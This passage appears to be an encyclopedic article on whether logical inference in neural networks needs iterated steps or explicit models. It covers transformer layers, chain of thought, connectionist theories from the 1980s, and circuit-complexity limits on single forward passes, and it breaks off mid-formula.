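# Immediate and multi-step reasoning in learned systems, and whether logical inference needs iteration

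## What a forward pass, a reasoning step and a state are

A trained neural network can answer a question at once, or it can first work out intermediate results, using each to get the next. Researchers disagree about whether logical inference, which means drawing conclusions that follow from premises, needs such intermediate results. They also disagree about whether a network can compute all of them internally before it produces a word, and whether it has to keep an explicit model of the things it reasons about. The dispute grew out of an argument that inference needs such a model.

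Most work on the question concerns large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, so what can count as a reasoning step depends on how a transformer computes.

### How a transformer produces an answer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that this vector is the sum of two others, one that depends on the token and one that depends on its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new vector for each, so the sequence keeps its length. These vectors are the network's hidden states.

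Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three further vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value flows into the position that issued the query. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was there before. In the notation of Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, slightly adapted,

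*x*(*i*, *ℓ*) = *x*(*i*, *ℓ* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *ℓ*) + *m*(*i*, *ℓ*),

where *x*(*i*, *ℓ*) is the hidden state at position *i* after layer *ℓ*, *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of the feed-forward network. A layer therefore revises the hidden states and does not start afresh.

In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of these tokens is chosen to come next. A forward pass is the whole run from the input through all the layers to one new token. To continue, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again.

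Even a single pass involves many transformations. A network with 40 layers rewrites its hidden states 40 times before the first token appears, and each layer works on the results of the one below. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the number of layers as a constant while the input may have any length, so the same 40 layers must process three premises or three thousand. The important distinction is therefore between a fixed number of steps and a number that can grow with the problem.

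### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose that A holds, and that A implies B, B implies C and C implies D. The textbook derivation of D takes three hops, where a hop is one inference or fact lookup whose result the next hop needs. The state is the information that a reasoning step reads and changes. Here it contains only A at the start, then A and B, then A, B and C, and finally all four letters. Hops are a property of the problem, and a network can match them to its layers in several ways.

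The network may make no hops at all. If it was trained on many similar puzzles, it can recall their usual answer. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, generated random puzzles of this type and measured how surface features correlated with whether the queried letter was provable. The correlation was 0.43 for the number of times the letter appeared and 0.28 for the number of rules. A network that only counted Ds would therefore beat chance. This is a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without carrying out the steps the problem describes. Removing the rule "B implies C" would expose it, because D would no longer follow even though the puzzle would look almost the same. Vompa and Tammet added similar pairs of puzzles to the training data, with nearly equal counts but opposite answers.

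A network can also apply one rule per layer. If the text lists the three rules and ends with the fact A, the first layer copies the premise of each rule to the position of its conclusion, so that one vector holds "A implies B". In the second layer, the final position matches its A against the premise of that rule and copies B. It gets C in the third layer and D in the fourth. Brinkmann and colleagues found a procedure much like this in a six-layer transformer they trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a given goal. The network works backwards, starting at the goal and climbing one level per layer, as if going from D to C to B to A. It gave the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. To test this account, they replaced a layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding height. Performance hardly changed for paths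 of up to five edges, one fewer than the number of layers.

General language models seem to use more layers to apply a rule. *A Implies B* (2024) studies three of them, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, on puzzles that contain one relevant rule and one distracting rule. It reports that, before the first token of the answer, separate groups of attention heads (the units that carry out attention side by side within a layer) locate the relevant rule, move it to where the answer will start, pick out the relevant fact and decide on the answer. In the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, typical heads for these four jobs are in layers 19, 23, 26 and 30, so applying a single rule spans about a dozen layers. One rule per layer looks more like what a small network can achieve when it is trained only on this kind of task.

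Layers can also advance by more than one rule each if they join rules before anything from A has reached them. In the second layer of the example, the final position takes over B as before, while the position that holds "C implies D" can take in "B implies C", which yields "B implies D". The third layer then connects A to B and B to D, so the network finishes one layer earlier. Longer chains save more layers, because the joined pieces at least double in length with every layer. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) formalised this kind of movement and proved that the maximum number of steps *L* attention layers can cover is between 2^(*L*−1) − 1 and (3^(*L*−1) − 1)/2, provided the hidden vectors are large enough. Where the maximum falls in that range depends on the order of the rules in the text, since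 attention reaches only backwards.

For three layers the two bounds are three and four steps, and the results from a three-layer transformer that Tian and colleagues trained fit them. It solved three-step chains perfectly. On four-step chains it was right about 90% of the time when the third rule came after both the second and the fourth, and about 20% otherwise. The tree-climbing network of Brinkmann and colleagues combines both methods. When the goal is more than five edges away, it climbs from several nodes in parallel and merges the stretches of path.

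Finally, the model can write the steps down. It produces "A holds, so B holds", then "B holds, so C holds", then "C holds, so D holds", and then answers. Text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues is called a chain of thought. Each token takes a forward pass, and each conclusion becomes part of the input for later passes, so no pass has to make more than one hop. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes generating *T* tokens as sending the input through *T* forward passes in sequence, with the tokens carrying information from one pass to the next. The extra capacity comes from this sequence and, according to the same paper, does not require the text to be readable or to describe faithfully how the model got its answer.

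With three rules the methods cost about the same, but they separate quickly as the chain grows:

| Method | Three rules | A thousand rules |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per layer | 4 layers | 1,001 layers |
| Joining rules | 3 layers | 8 to 11 layers, depending on the order of the rules |
| Written steps | 3 written conclusions, any number of layers that can make one hop | 1,000 written conclusions, the same layers |

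### Immediate answers and latent reasoning

An immediate answer is one with no reasoning text between question and answer. A model can produce one by recalling it, by applying one rule per layer or by joining rules, so the answer alone does not reveal the method. An immediate answer can also take more than one forward pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* passes. Its "single-pass condition" tries to exclude written intermediate results, but only by limiting answers to 32 tokens on some tests and 256 on programming tasks.

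Latent reasoning is multi-step inference that a network carries out in its hidden states rather than in text. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it through a two-stage scheme in which the model produces a trace from the question, then an answer from the question and the trace. The reasoning is explicit if the trace is text and implicit if it consists of internal states. This distinction depends on whether a reader can see the steps, not on whether the number of steps can grow. Latent reasoning therefore includes computation across the layers of a single pass, and *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the number of layers as the main limit on what that computation can do. It also includes networks that feed a hidden state back as the next input in place of a word, or that run the same layers several times, and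 these can take more steps when a problem needs them.

Current models write reasoning text by default. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude 5 and later models do this by default, and developers cannot turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI rejects requests for GPT-6.2 Astra to answer without reasoning but allows them for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. Researchers also test models' immediate answers. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before their answers.

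### The serial, feedback and explicit-model claims

The statement that reasoning "needs steps" can mean at least three things, and the example pulls them apart.

The serial claim is that some inferences need many dependent steps, whatever carries them out. The relevant measure is serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Serial depth can be much smaller than the number of rules in a chain, because rules can be joined. Joining shortens the three-hop chain from A to D, and it reduces a thousand hops to about ten rounds. The serial claim is therefore true only if some inferences still have a large serial depth however their steps are regrouped. Researchers have begun to measure serial depth in real models, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah do in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

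The feedback claim is that the dependent steps do not all fit in one forward pass, so the network has to take a result back in and process it again. This can be false even when the steps do depend on each other. A six-layer network that applies one rule per layer can go through B and C to reach D without using all its layers. The same network would run out of layers on a chain of a thousand rules, unless it wrote down an intermediate result or found a way to combine rules. Whether the feedback claim is true therefore depends on the network's depth and the method it uses.

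Vompa and Tammet trained transformers on puzzles up to six hops deep, both to answer directly and to write out the derivation. As the number of layers increased from 8 to 128, direct answers caught up with written derivations on puzzles of up to six hops, but written derivations stayed ahead on deeper ones. This shows that extra layers can replace written steps over a limited range. The result does not carry over directly to ordinary language models, because the networks were small, the puzzles were artificial, and training on the derivations considerably improved the direct answers.

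The explicit-model claim is about the form of the state. It holds that inference works on a structured representation whose parts stand for the things reasoned about. In the example, this would be something like a list that marks each letter as proved or not, together with the rules that link the letters. Such a representation does not require feedback. Vompa and Tammet could determine which letters were provable from the hidden states within a single pass, and did so more accurately as they added layers. It is harder to establish whether the network used this information as a list of proved letters would suggest, and they present their account of the mechanism as an interpretation.

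Feedback without an explicit model is also conceivable. For example, a loop could store only the latest letter. It starts with A, looks up the rule that leads from A to B, replaces A with B, and repeats until it reaches D. By then it has no record that A, B or C is true, and it has never represented the whole situation. A defender of the explicit-model claim could answer that even a single stored letter stands for something, and that the loop still consults the rules. The disagreement is then about how much structure a state needs to count as a model.

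## The argument that inference needs an explicit model

The argument comes from the 1980s, when some psychologists and computer scientists were modelling the mind with networks of simple, interconnected units, an approach known as connectionism. These networks were good at recognising patterns but seemed badly suited to logic. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, tried to explain how a mind built this way could reason. Hinton took the argument further in two later papers.

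### Settling on an answer

In the networks that Rumelhart and colleagues describe, each unit stands for a hypothesis and each connection for a constraint between two hypotheses. Their illustration is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing either left or right. Sixteen units represent its corners, eight for each reading. Units excite their neighbours within the same reading and inhibit their rivals in the other. The simulation picks a unit at random, moves its activation up or down according to the input it receives, and then picks another. These changes push up an overall measure of fit,

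*G* = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) *a*(*i*) *a*(*j*) + Σ *input*(*i*) *a*(*i*),

where *a*(*i*) is the activation of unit *i*, *w*(*i*, *j*) is the strength of its connection to unit *j*, and *input*(*i*) is what it receives from the drawing. Once no change can raise *G* any further, the network has settled. Sixteen on-off units have 65,536 possible combinations, yet this network nearly always ends in one of two, with every unit for one reading on and every unit for the other off.

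Rumelhart and colleagues suppose that people take a few tenths of a second to settle into a state and stay in it for about half a second. A mental event shorter than that would be a single parallel process, and one lasting several seconds would be a series of such processes. They offer these figures as rough guesses and call this part of their account "highly speculative".

Some problems need more than one settling. A chess expert can look at a board and see the right move, but few people, if any, can see the answer to 343 × 822. Once the numbers are written one above the other, though, they can see that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 changes the page, which lets them see what to do next. Rumelhart and colleagues think that people do logic in the same way. On this account, none of people's basic mental operations is logical, but they can reach logical conclusions because they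 can match patterns quickly, anticipate the effects of their actions, and arrange marks in the world to stand for something else.

People also learn to imagine the marks. To find out what follows from "all A are B" and "no C are B", someone can draw a circle for A inside a larger one for B, put C in a separate circle, and see that no A is C. The same person can imagine the circles instead, but Rumelhart and colleagues think this ability comes from experience with real drawings. They accept that people reason with mental models in this sense. They also admit that their account may not explain how someone invented the circles, since that may take a kind of abstract thinking that pattern matching does not explain.

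### A network that plays against itself

Once a network has settled, it stays in that state until its input changes. The input may change by itself, as it does for someone watching a film, or because the network has acted on the world. To change the input without relying on the world, Rumelhart and colleagues divide the system into two networks. One takes in a situation and settles on an action. The other takes in that action and settles on a prediction of the resulting situation. If the prediction goes back to the first network as its next input, the pair can run through a series of actions without carrying any of them out.

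They built such a pair for tic-tac-toe and set the connections by hand. The playing network has 67 units. Eighteen record where its own pieces and the opponent's are, nine stand for the possible moves, and the other 40 detect five kinds of pattern in the board's eight lines, such as an empty line or a line with two enemy pieces. A line with two friendly pieces strongly excites the move that would complete it. In one run the network had the centre and its opponent had both upper corners, and activity built up for the blocking move between them until the network settled on it. The predicting network is a copy with friendly and enemy pieces swapped. Once connected, the two networks played a whole game, in which the imagined opponent replied badly to the opening and lost.

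The example shows that networks that settle can take a series of dependent steps without outside input. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the pair plays out a single line of moves and never compares alternatives, and because the designers divided the board into 18 units themselves.

### Hinton's intuitive and rational inference

Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, reached a similar division while working on a different problem, how to fit a complicated structure into a fixed number of units. A room may contain a picture of another room. A network needs as many units to interpret the pictured room as it does for the real one, and it should apply the same knowledge to both. Hinton's solution is to use the whole network for one thing at a time. While the real room is in focus, a few units hold a reduced description of the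 picture. When the focus moves to the picture, a full description of it occupies the whole network. The same picture therefore has two quite different patterns of activity, depending on the focus.

Hinton compares this shift to following a pointer, the stored address that a computer program uses to get from one record to another. The network also has to store what it was representing before, so that it can go back. Hinton suggests doing this with changes in the connection strengths that fade quickly. Anything too complex for one settling takes a sequence of settlings, and after each one the network may change which parts of the world its units represent. Hinton finds it tempting to treat each such change as one step in a train of thought.

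Hinton's 1990 paper *Mapping Part-Whole Hierarchies into Connectionist Networks*, which the blog post *Inference and reasoning* (2016) quotes at length, calls the two kinds of inference "intuitive" and "rational". In an intuitive inference, some units hold the premises fixed, the network settles once, and other units then represent the conclusion. A rational inference uses parts of the network for several intuitive inferences in sequence. Its defining feature is that the mapping between things and units changes along the way. Hinton explains that the sequence alone doesn't define rational inference, because settling also takes many small steps and easy conclusions may emerge early, so a single settling can look like a chain of inferences.

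The blog post likens a settling to a forward pass, but the two are only partly alike, because a settling continues until the state stops changing, while a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. A transformer could also arguably meet Hinton's criterion for "rational" inference within a single pass. When it applies one rule per layer, the vector at the final position represents A, then B, then C.

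### Why the state should have parts

So far the argument requires something that changes between settlings, but doesn't specify its form. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for a specific form in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), based on what they call systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Their explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. If every thought were an indivisible unit, we would have no reason to expect someone who could think the first to be able to think the second, just as a traveller can memorise one sentence of a phrase book and not the next.

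Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to inference. A person who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q", because a procedure that detaches one part of a conjunction works on both. A network with a separate unit for each conjunction might make the longer inference but not the shorter one. It might even simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six. They hold that no real mind has gaps like these.

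The parts must also keep their meaning from one premise to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only because "slower than" names the same relation both times. If the second premise were that rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing would follow about the relative speed of turtles and Ferraris, even though both relations are transitive. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn use this point to criticize Hinton's proposal for units that represent an identity and a role at once. If "John as lover" and "John as loved" are two primitive features, nothing in the network makes them both about John.

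The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed a different kind of structure in *Mental Models* (1983). On his theory, people understand premises by building a model of the situation and draw conclusions by inspecting it. Someone who hears that the cup is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the spoon can picture the three in a row and see that the cup is to the left of the spoon, without using any rule about "left of". If the cup and the spoon are both to the left of the plate, the person has to consider two possible arrangements. The theory predicts that problems with more possible models are harder, and experiments by Johnson-Laird and his colleagues support this. Other psychologists believe that people apply rules of proof to sentences in the mind, and explain difficulty by the length of the proof and the rules it uses. Both camps assume that the state has parts, but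 they disagree about whether it resembles a situation or a list of sentences.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, updated the idea of a predicting network in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He describes two ways for a machine to act. In the reactive mode, a network turns perception directly into an action. In the planning mode, the machine proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and another component estimates how bad those states would be. The machine adjusts the sequence to improve the predicted outcome before it acts. This adds the comparison of alternatives that the 1986 pair of tic-tac-toe networks lacked. The paper proposes a design but does not test whether a machine without a world model would fail.

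### The argument as premises and conclusion

None of these authors makes the whole argument, but their contributions fit together roughly as follows.

1. A network answers at once by settling into a state that fits its input and its connections.
2. For some logical problems, no single settling reaches the conclusion.
3. The network must then settle repeatedly, and something has to change in between, since an unchanged input leaves it where it is.
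4. Whatever changes must represent the problem part by part, or later steps could not build on earlier ones.

Therefore, solving these problems requires an explicit model that the reasoner updates step by step.

Only the last premise concerns models. The others concern steps, and they could all be true of a reasoner whose changing state has no parts. The two kinds of premise also have separate support. Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasons for structure do not depend on a sequence of steps, because inferring P from "P and Q" takes only one. If they are right, even an immediate answer needs a structured state. The multiplication example shows why people need several steps, and it would be just as convincing if Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong.

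### How much fits into one settling

Hinton himself gave a good reason to doubt that logical problems divide neatly into those that need a sequence of steps and those that do not. A computer can multiply two integers with a sequence of instructions, or with a single instruction that uses a dedicated circuit. The circuit is faster but less flexible, and may work for 32-bit numbers but fail for 33-bit ones. A computer cannot add to its built-in instructions as it runs, but people apparently can do the equivalent, because an inference that once took a sequence of steps may become intuitive with enough repetition.

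In the 1988 paper, Hinton suggests how this might happen. Long experience in a field gives the network reduced descriptions that capture the field's regularities. More of the inference can then happen through direct interactions between these descriptions, so the network needs to shift its focus less often. In reading, for example, a module that identifies one letter at a time could train other units to identify all the letters of a word in parallel. LeCun similarly proposes that machines could use the results of planning to train a reactive network.

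Whether a person can "see" an answer therefore depends on their training as well as on the problem. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) tested this on logic in *Connectionism and the Mind*, where they built a network that classifies short arguments as valid or invalid in a single pass. One argument is "If A, then not C; not C; therefore A", which is invalid. Fourteen input units encode the two premises and the conclusion, two hidden layers of ten units each process them, and three output units indicate the argument's form and whether it is valid.

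Bechtel and Abrahamsen generated 576 arguments and divided them into three sets of 192. After training on one set, the network correctly judged every argument in it and 139 of the 192 in a second set, where guessing would give about 24. They then trained it on both sets, and it correctly judged 161 of the 192 in the third, or 84%. Pattern recognition therefore did well on a task that logicians describe with rules.

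The network's ability also falls short of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe. It had seen every form of argument in training but still misjudged 31 new instances, and they think minds don't have gaps of this kind. Bechtel replies from his experience teaching logic that students have gaps too. Error rates of 25% are not unusual even on straightforward tests, and students learn the forms gradually, with much practice. But the network needed far more practice, with 576,000 trials for the first set alone, compared with a few hundred for a slow student. In work that Bechtel and Abrahamsen report, Berkeley and colleagues trained a similar network that was easier to analyse. They found standard rules of logic in it, along with defaults such as treating an argument with "or" as valid unless something else stood out.

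People may also judge some arguments quickly. The psychologist Wim De Neys has studied problems in which logic and belief conflict, such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow. In *Fast Logic?* (2017), Bago and De Neys asked people to answer under time pressure while holding a visual pattern in memory, then let them think and answer again. Most people who gave the logical answer the second time had also given it the first time. De Neys calls these fast responses logical intuitions.

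The finding counts against the view that people reach logical answers only by slowly correcting a faulty first impression. It is weaker evidence that they need only one settling, because the time limits in such experiments are measured in seconds, long enough for several settlings by Rumelhart and colleagues' estimate. A fast correct answer may also come from a shortcut.

Practice, the validity network and logical intuitions all show that more logic can be done in one settling than the multiplication example suggests, but not that any amount can. The arguments that Bechtel and Abrahamsen used all have two premises and fill exactly 14 units, and Hinton's circuit fails if the numbers are one bit longer. So the premise that some problems need more than one settling is best supported as a claim about problem size. Applying it to a particular kind of problem would require working out how many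 dependent steps that kind of problem needs, which neither Hinton nor Rumelhart and colleagues attempted.

### Whether repeated steps need an internal model

Howard Margolis, whose work Bechtel and Abrahamsen discuss, suggested that reasoning might simply be a series of acts of pattern recognition, in which each result cues the next. Bechtel built a network that constructs formal proofs in this way. It takes as input the conclusion to be proved, the premises and the steps completed so far, and outputs the next step. For example, to derive "S and Q" from "P and Q", "if P, then not R" and "R or S", it should produce P, then "not R", S, Q and finally "S and Q".

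Bechtel trained the network on 756 proofs that followed 14 patterns. In 252 further proofs with the same patterns, it got 767 of 936 steps right (82%). In proofs that followed six new patterns, it got 198 of 252 steps right (79%). Accuracy fell only slightly when the order of the steps was new, which suggests that the network had learned something about when to apply a rule, rather than just memorising whole proofs. An accuracy of about 80% is still modest for proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate the steps that follow.

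In this design the record of the proof stays on the input units, much as it would stay on paper for a student. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that a system can manipulate external symbols logically without necessarily having a mechanism that manipulates symbols internally. This supports Rumelhart and colleagues' account of multiplication on paper, and it weakens the inference that a system that works in repeated steps must have an internal model. The state still has explicit parts, with separate units for each letter and connective in each line of the proof, but the designers put that structure into the input and the network only had to read it. A language model that writes a chain of thought similarly keeps the record of its steps in its own text.

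LeCun's reasons for a world model apply more to planning actions than to logical inference. A machine may be unable to undo an action in the world, so it has good reason to predict the result first. But a reasoner can write a line of a proof, look at it and cross it out, and the page already contains everything the next step needs.

### Whether the parts have to be symbols

Even if inference needs a structured state, the structure need not consist of symbols placed side by side. Smolensky described a way to spread the parts of a structure over many units and still recover them, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* and, more fully, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The method represents each role, and each thing that fills a role, as a list of numbers. It binds a role to its filler by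 multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and it represents a whole structure by adding the results for all the pairs.

In a small example, John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). John as lover gives the products 1, 1, 2, 2, and the girl as loved one gives 3, −3, 1, −1. Their sum, 4, −2, 3, 1, is a pattern across four units that represents John loving the girl. If the girl loves John, the pattern is 4, 2, 3, −1. No unit stands for John in either pattern. We can find the lover in the first pattern by multiplying each pair of values by the role of lover and adding, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Half of (2, 4) is (1, 2), which is John. Dividing by two corrects for the length of the role's list, and the loved one drops out because the two roles are at right angles.

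A network that can represent one of these facts this way has what it needs to represent the other, so the method seems to deliver systematicity without a separate symbol for each part. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John is not actually a component of the pattern and so cannot cause anything that happens next. They also objected that nothing in a network's design compels it to use such patterns, whereas the symbolic theory is supposed to explain why minds are always systematic. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky and denies that the method is really a symbol system.

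That last question matters because of a dilemma that *Systematicity redux* attributes to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A network that does not explain systematicity fails as a theory of thought, and a network that explains it by implementing a system of structured symbols is not an alternative to such a system. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) reply that connectionists had been building structured representations into networks for years, so structure cannot be the main point of disagreement. By 1994 there were many candidate networks, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

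The explicit-model claim depends little on which side deserves the credit, since Smolensky's patterns have parts that stand for things and would satisfy the claim either way. Comparisons between networks with such structure and networks without it are more useful evidence. Phillips and Halford report psychological data in which people generalise on the basis of structure alone, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said they do. In simulations, networks built on tensor products generalised to the same degree, but two common types of network did not. These results support the view that people generalise by using a structured state, but they leave open whether training alone would produce such a state in an ordinary network. If it did, the parts could be spread over the units, as John is in the example, and nobody would find them by looking for a single unit that stands for each part.

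## How many dependent steps an inference requires

Rumelhart and colleagues argued that some problems need more than one settling, but they did not say how the number grows with the size of the problem. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, offers a way to find out because it distinguishes steps that must happen in sequence from steps that can run in parallel. For logical inference, the number of sequential steps depends on the form of the rules. A chain of rules with one premise each can be followed in far fewer sequential steps than it has rules, but such a reduction is probably not possible in general when rules have several premises.

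### Circuits, depth and size

A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate takes in bits (ones and zeros) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses a single bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so with one processor per gate, depth corresponds to the time the computation takes. The serial depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that solves it.

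The limit on circuit size matters because a large enough circuit can look up any answer. It needs only three levels to answer any yes-or-no question about inputs of a fixed length. The first level uses NOT gates to reverse bits where necessary, the second has one AND gate for each input whose answer is yes, and the third combines the results with an OR gate. For inputs of 100 bits, though, this could take about 10^30 gates. Theorists therefore consider only circuits of polynomial size, in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They also require that one simple program can build the circuits for all input lengths. Otherwise a designer could wire in answers that no program can compute, such as whether the *n*th computer program ever stops. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses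 this example to explain the rule.

Four classes of problem matter here, all with circuits of polynomial size:

| Class | Depth and gates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Same depth for every input length; majority gates; any number of inputs per gate | Multiplying two whole numbers |
| NC1 | Depth grows with log *n*; at most two inputs per gate | Combining *n* permutations of five objects |
| TC1 | Depth grows with log *n*; majority gates; any number of inputs per gate | Following chains of one-premise rules |
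| P | No limit on depth | Drawing conclusions from rules with several premises |

P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. The classes TC2, TC3 and so on lie between TC1 and P, and their depth grows with the square of log *n*, its cube, and so on. Theorists call such depths polylogarithmic, and the classes together make up NC. For a million inputs, log *n* (base 2 throughout this section) is about 20 and its square about 400, so polylogarithmic depth can be much smaller than *n*.

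Each class in the table contains the one above it. Most theorists believe that each is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even the question of whether TC0 equals P is open. Every impossibility result below therefore assumes that the relevant classes differ.

Multiplication's place in the table may be surprising, because Rumelhart and colleagues used 343 × 822 to show why people need a sequence of steps. But a wide enough circuit can multiply numbers of any length in a fixed number of levels, so people's need for steps here comes from how they calculate.

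### Why one forward pass falls in TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that TC0 circuits can do anything a transformer can do in a single forward pass. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision, with each number in the network stored in a number of bits proportional to log *n* for a text of *n* tokens. This is enough to tell the positions apart, since 20 bits can number a million of them, but far too little to store the whole text in one number.

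The proof replaces the network with gates, layer by layer, and its main tool is the lookup circuit. A value of *c* log *n* bits has only *n*^*c* possible settings, so a circuit that looks up the answer for each of them has polynomial size and three levels. Such circuits can do everything that happens at one position or between two positions, whatever the network has learned. The only other operation is to add up contributions from all *n* positions, and majority gates can do that in a fixed number of levels, *s*. One layer of the transformer then takes

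- three levels to compare each pair of positions,
- *s* levels to add up the resulting scores,
- three levels to weight the information from each position by its score,
- *s* levels to add up the weighted information,
- three levels to combine the result with what was there before.

Encoding the tokens and their positions takes three more levels, so a network of *L* layers takes 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L* levels in total. For 40 layers, that is 363 + 80*s*. The formula has no term for the length of the text.

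If TC0 is smaller than P, there are problems that no such network can solve exactly in one pass for inputs of every length, however it is trained. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations and reasoning with the many-premise rules in the table. The proof does not apply to a model that reads back its own output, and according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that writes out a polynomial number of steps can solve every problem in P.

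The limitation arises because the transformer processes all positions at once, which also gives it its main practical advantage, fast training on parallel hardware. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### Chains of rules with one premise

Take eight rules that form a chain: A implies B, B implies C, and so on up to H implies I. Someone who starts at A and applies one rule at a time reaches I after eight steps. Joining rules, which lets a transformer save layers on long chains, doubles the length of the links in every round and takes only three:

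| Round | Longest links | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One rule | A implies B, B implies C |
| 1 | Two rules | A implies C, C implies E, E implies G, G implies I |
| 2 | Four rules | A implies E, E implies I |
| 3 | Eight rules | A implies I |

After *r* rounds the links span up to 2^*r* rules, so spanning a million rules takes only 20 rounds. This works because joining two rules produces another rule of the same kind, with one premise and one conclusion.

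In a real puzzle the rules come in any order, with others that lead nowhere, so a general method has to try every letter as a possible midpoint. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer can do this. They treat the letters as points and the rules as arrows between them, so that whether I follows from A becomes the question of whether the arrows lead from A to I, a problem known as reachability. Let *B*(*r*, *i*, *j*) mean that some path of at most 2^*r* arrows leads from *i* to *j*. Each round computes

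*C*(*r* + 1, *i*, *k*, *j*) = *B*(*r*, *i*, *k*) and *B*(*r*, *k*, *j*),

*B*(*r* + 1, *i*, *j*) = *C*(*r* + 1, *i*, *k*, *j*) for at least one *k*.

One layer computes all the values of *C* and the next all the values of *B*. With 18 more layers for preparation and readout, the network needs 18 + 2⌈log *n*⌉ layers for *n* letters, where the brackets mean rounding up. It also needs *n*³ filler tokens, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. These have no relevant content and only give the network more positions to compute in. The method reduces depth by doing far more computation. For the nine letters in the example, it checks 729 combinations in every round, whereas a person going along the chain would apply eight rules.

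Reachability is probably not in TC0, so a network of fixed depth could not solve it for every length. It also seems to need at least roughly logarithmic depth. The evidence comes from the closely related problem of connectivity, whether any path joins two points, in a model of parallel computing where many machines exchange messages in rounds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports that all known methods with limited memory per machine seem to take about log *n* rounds when the connections are sparse, and that researchers now base other proofs on the conjecture that no method can do better.

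### Keeping track of permutations

The doubling method also works on problems that don't look like chains of rules. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a long list of shuffles each rearranges all five. A person would normally find the cups' final positions by applying the shuffles in order. But two successive shuffles amount to a single shuffle, so a machine can combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one shuffle remains. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds.

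Some tasks of this kind need even fewer dependent steps. If every instruction flips a switch, the order doesn't matter, so a circuit of fixed depth can find the result by counting the flips and checking whether the number is odd. Fixed-depth methods also exist for combining shuffles of up to four objects. Nobody knows one for five objects, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that combining such shuffles is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can combine sequences of these shuffles of every length. This makes permutations of five objects the standard theoretical test of state tracking, the ability to follow a situation through a series of changes.

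Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They gave the networks between 6 and 24 layers and measured the longest sequence on which each stayed at least 95% accurate. The best runs at each depth fitted the line

layers = 4.8 log *n* − 15.8,

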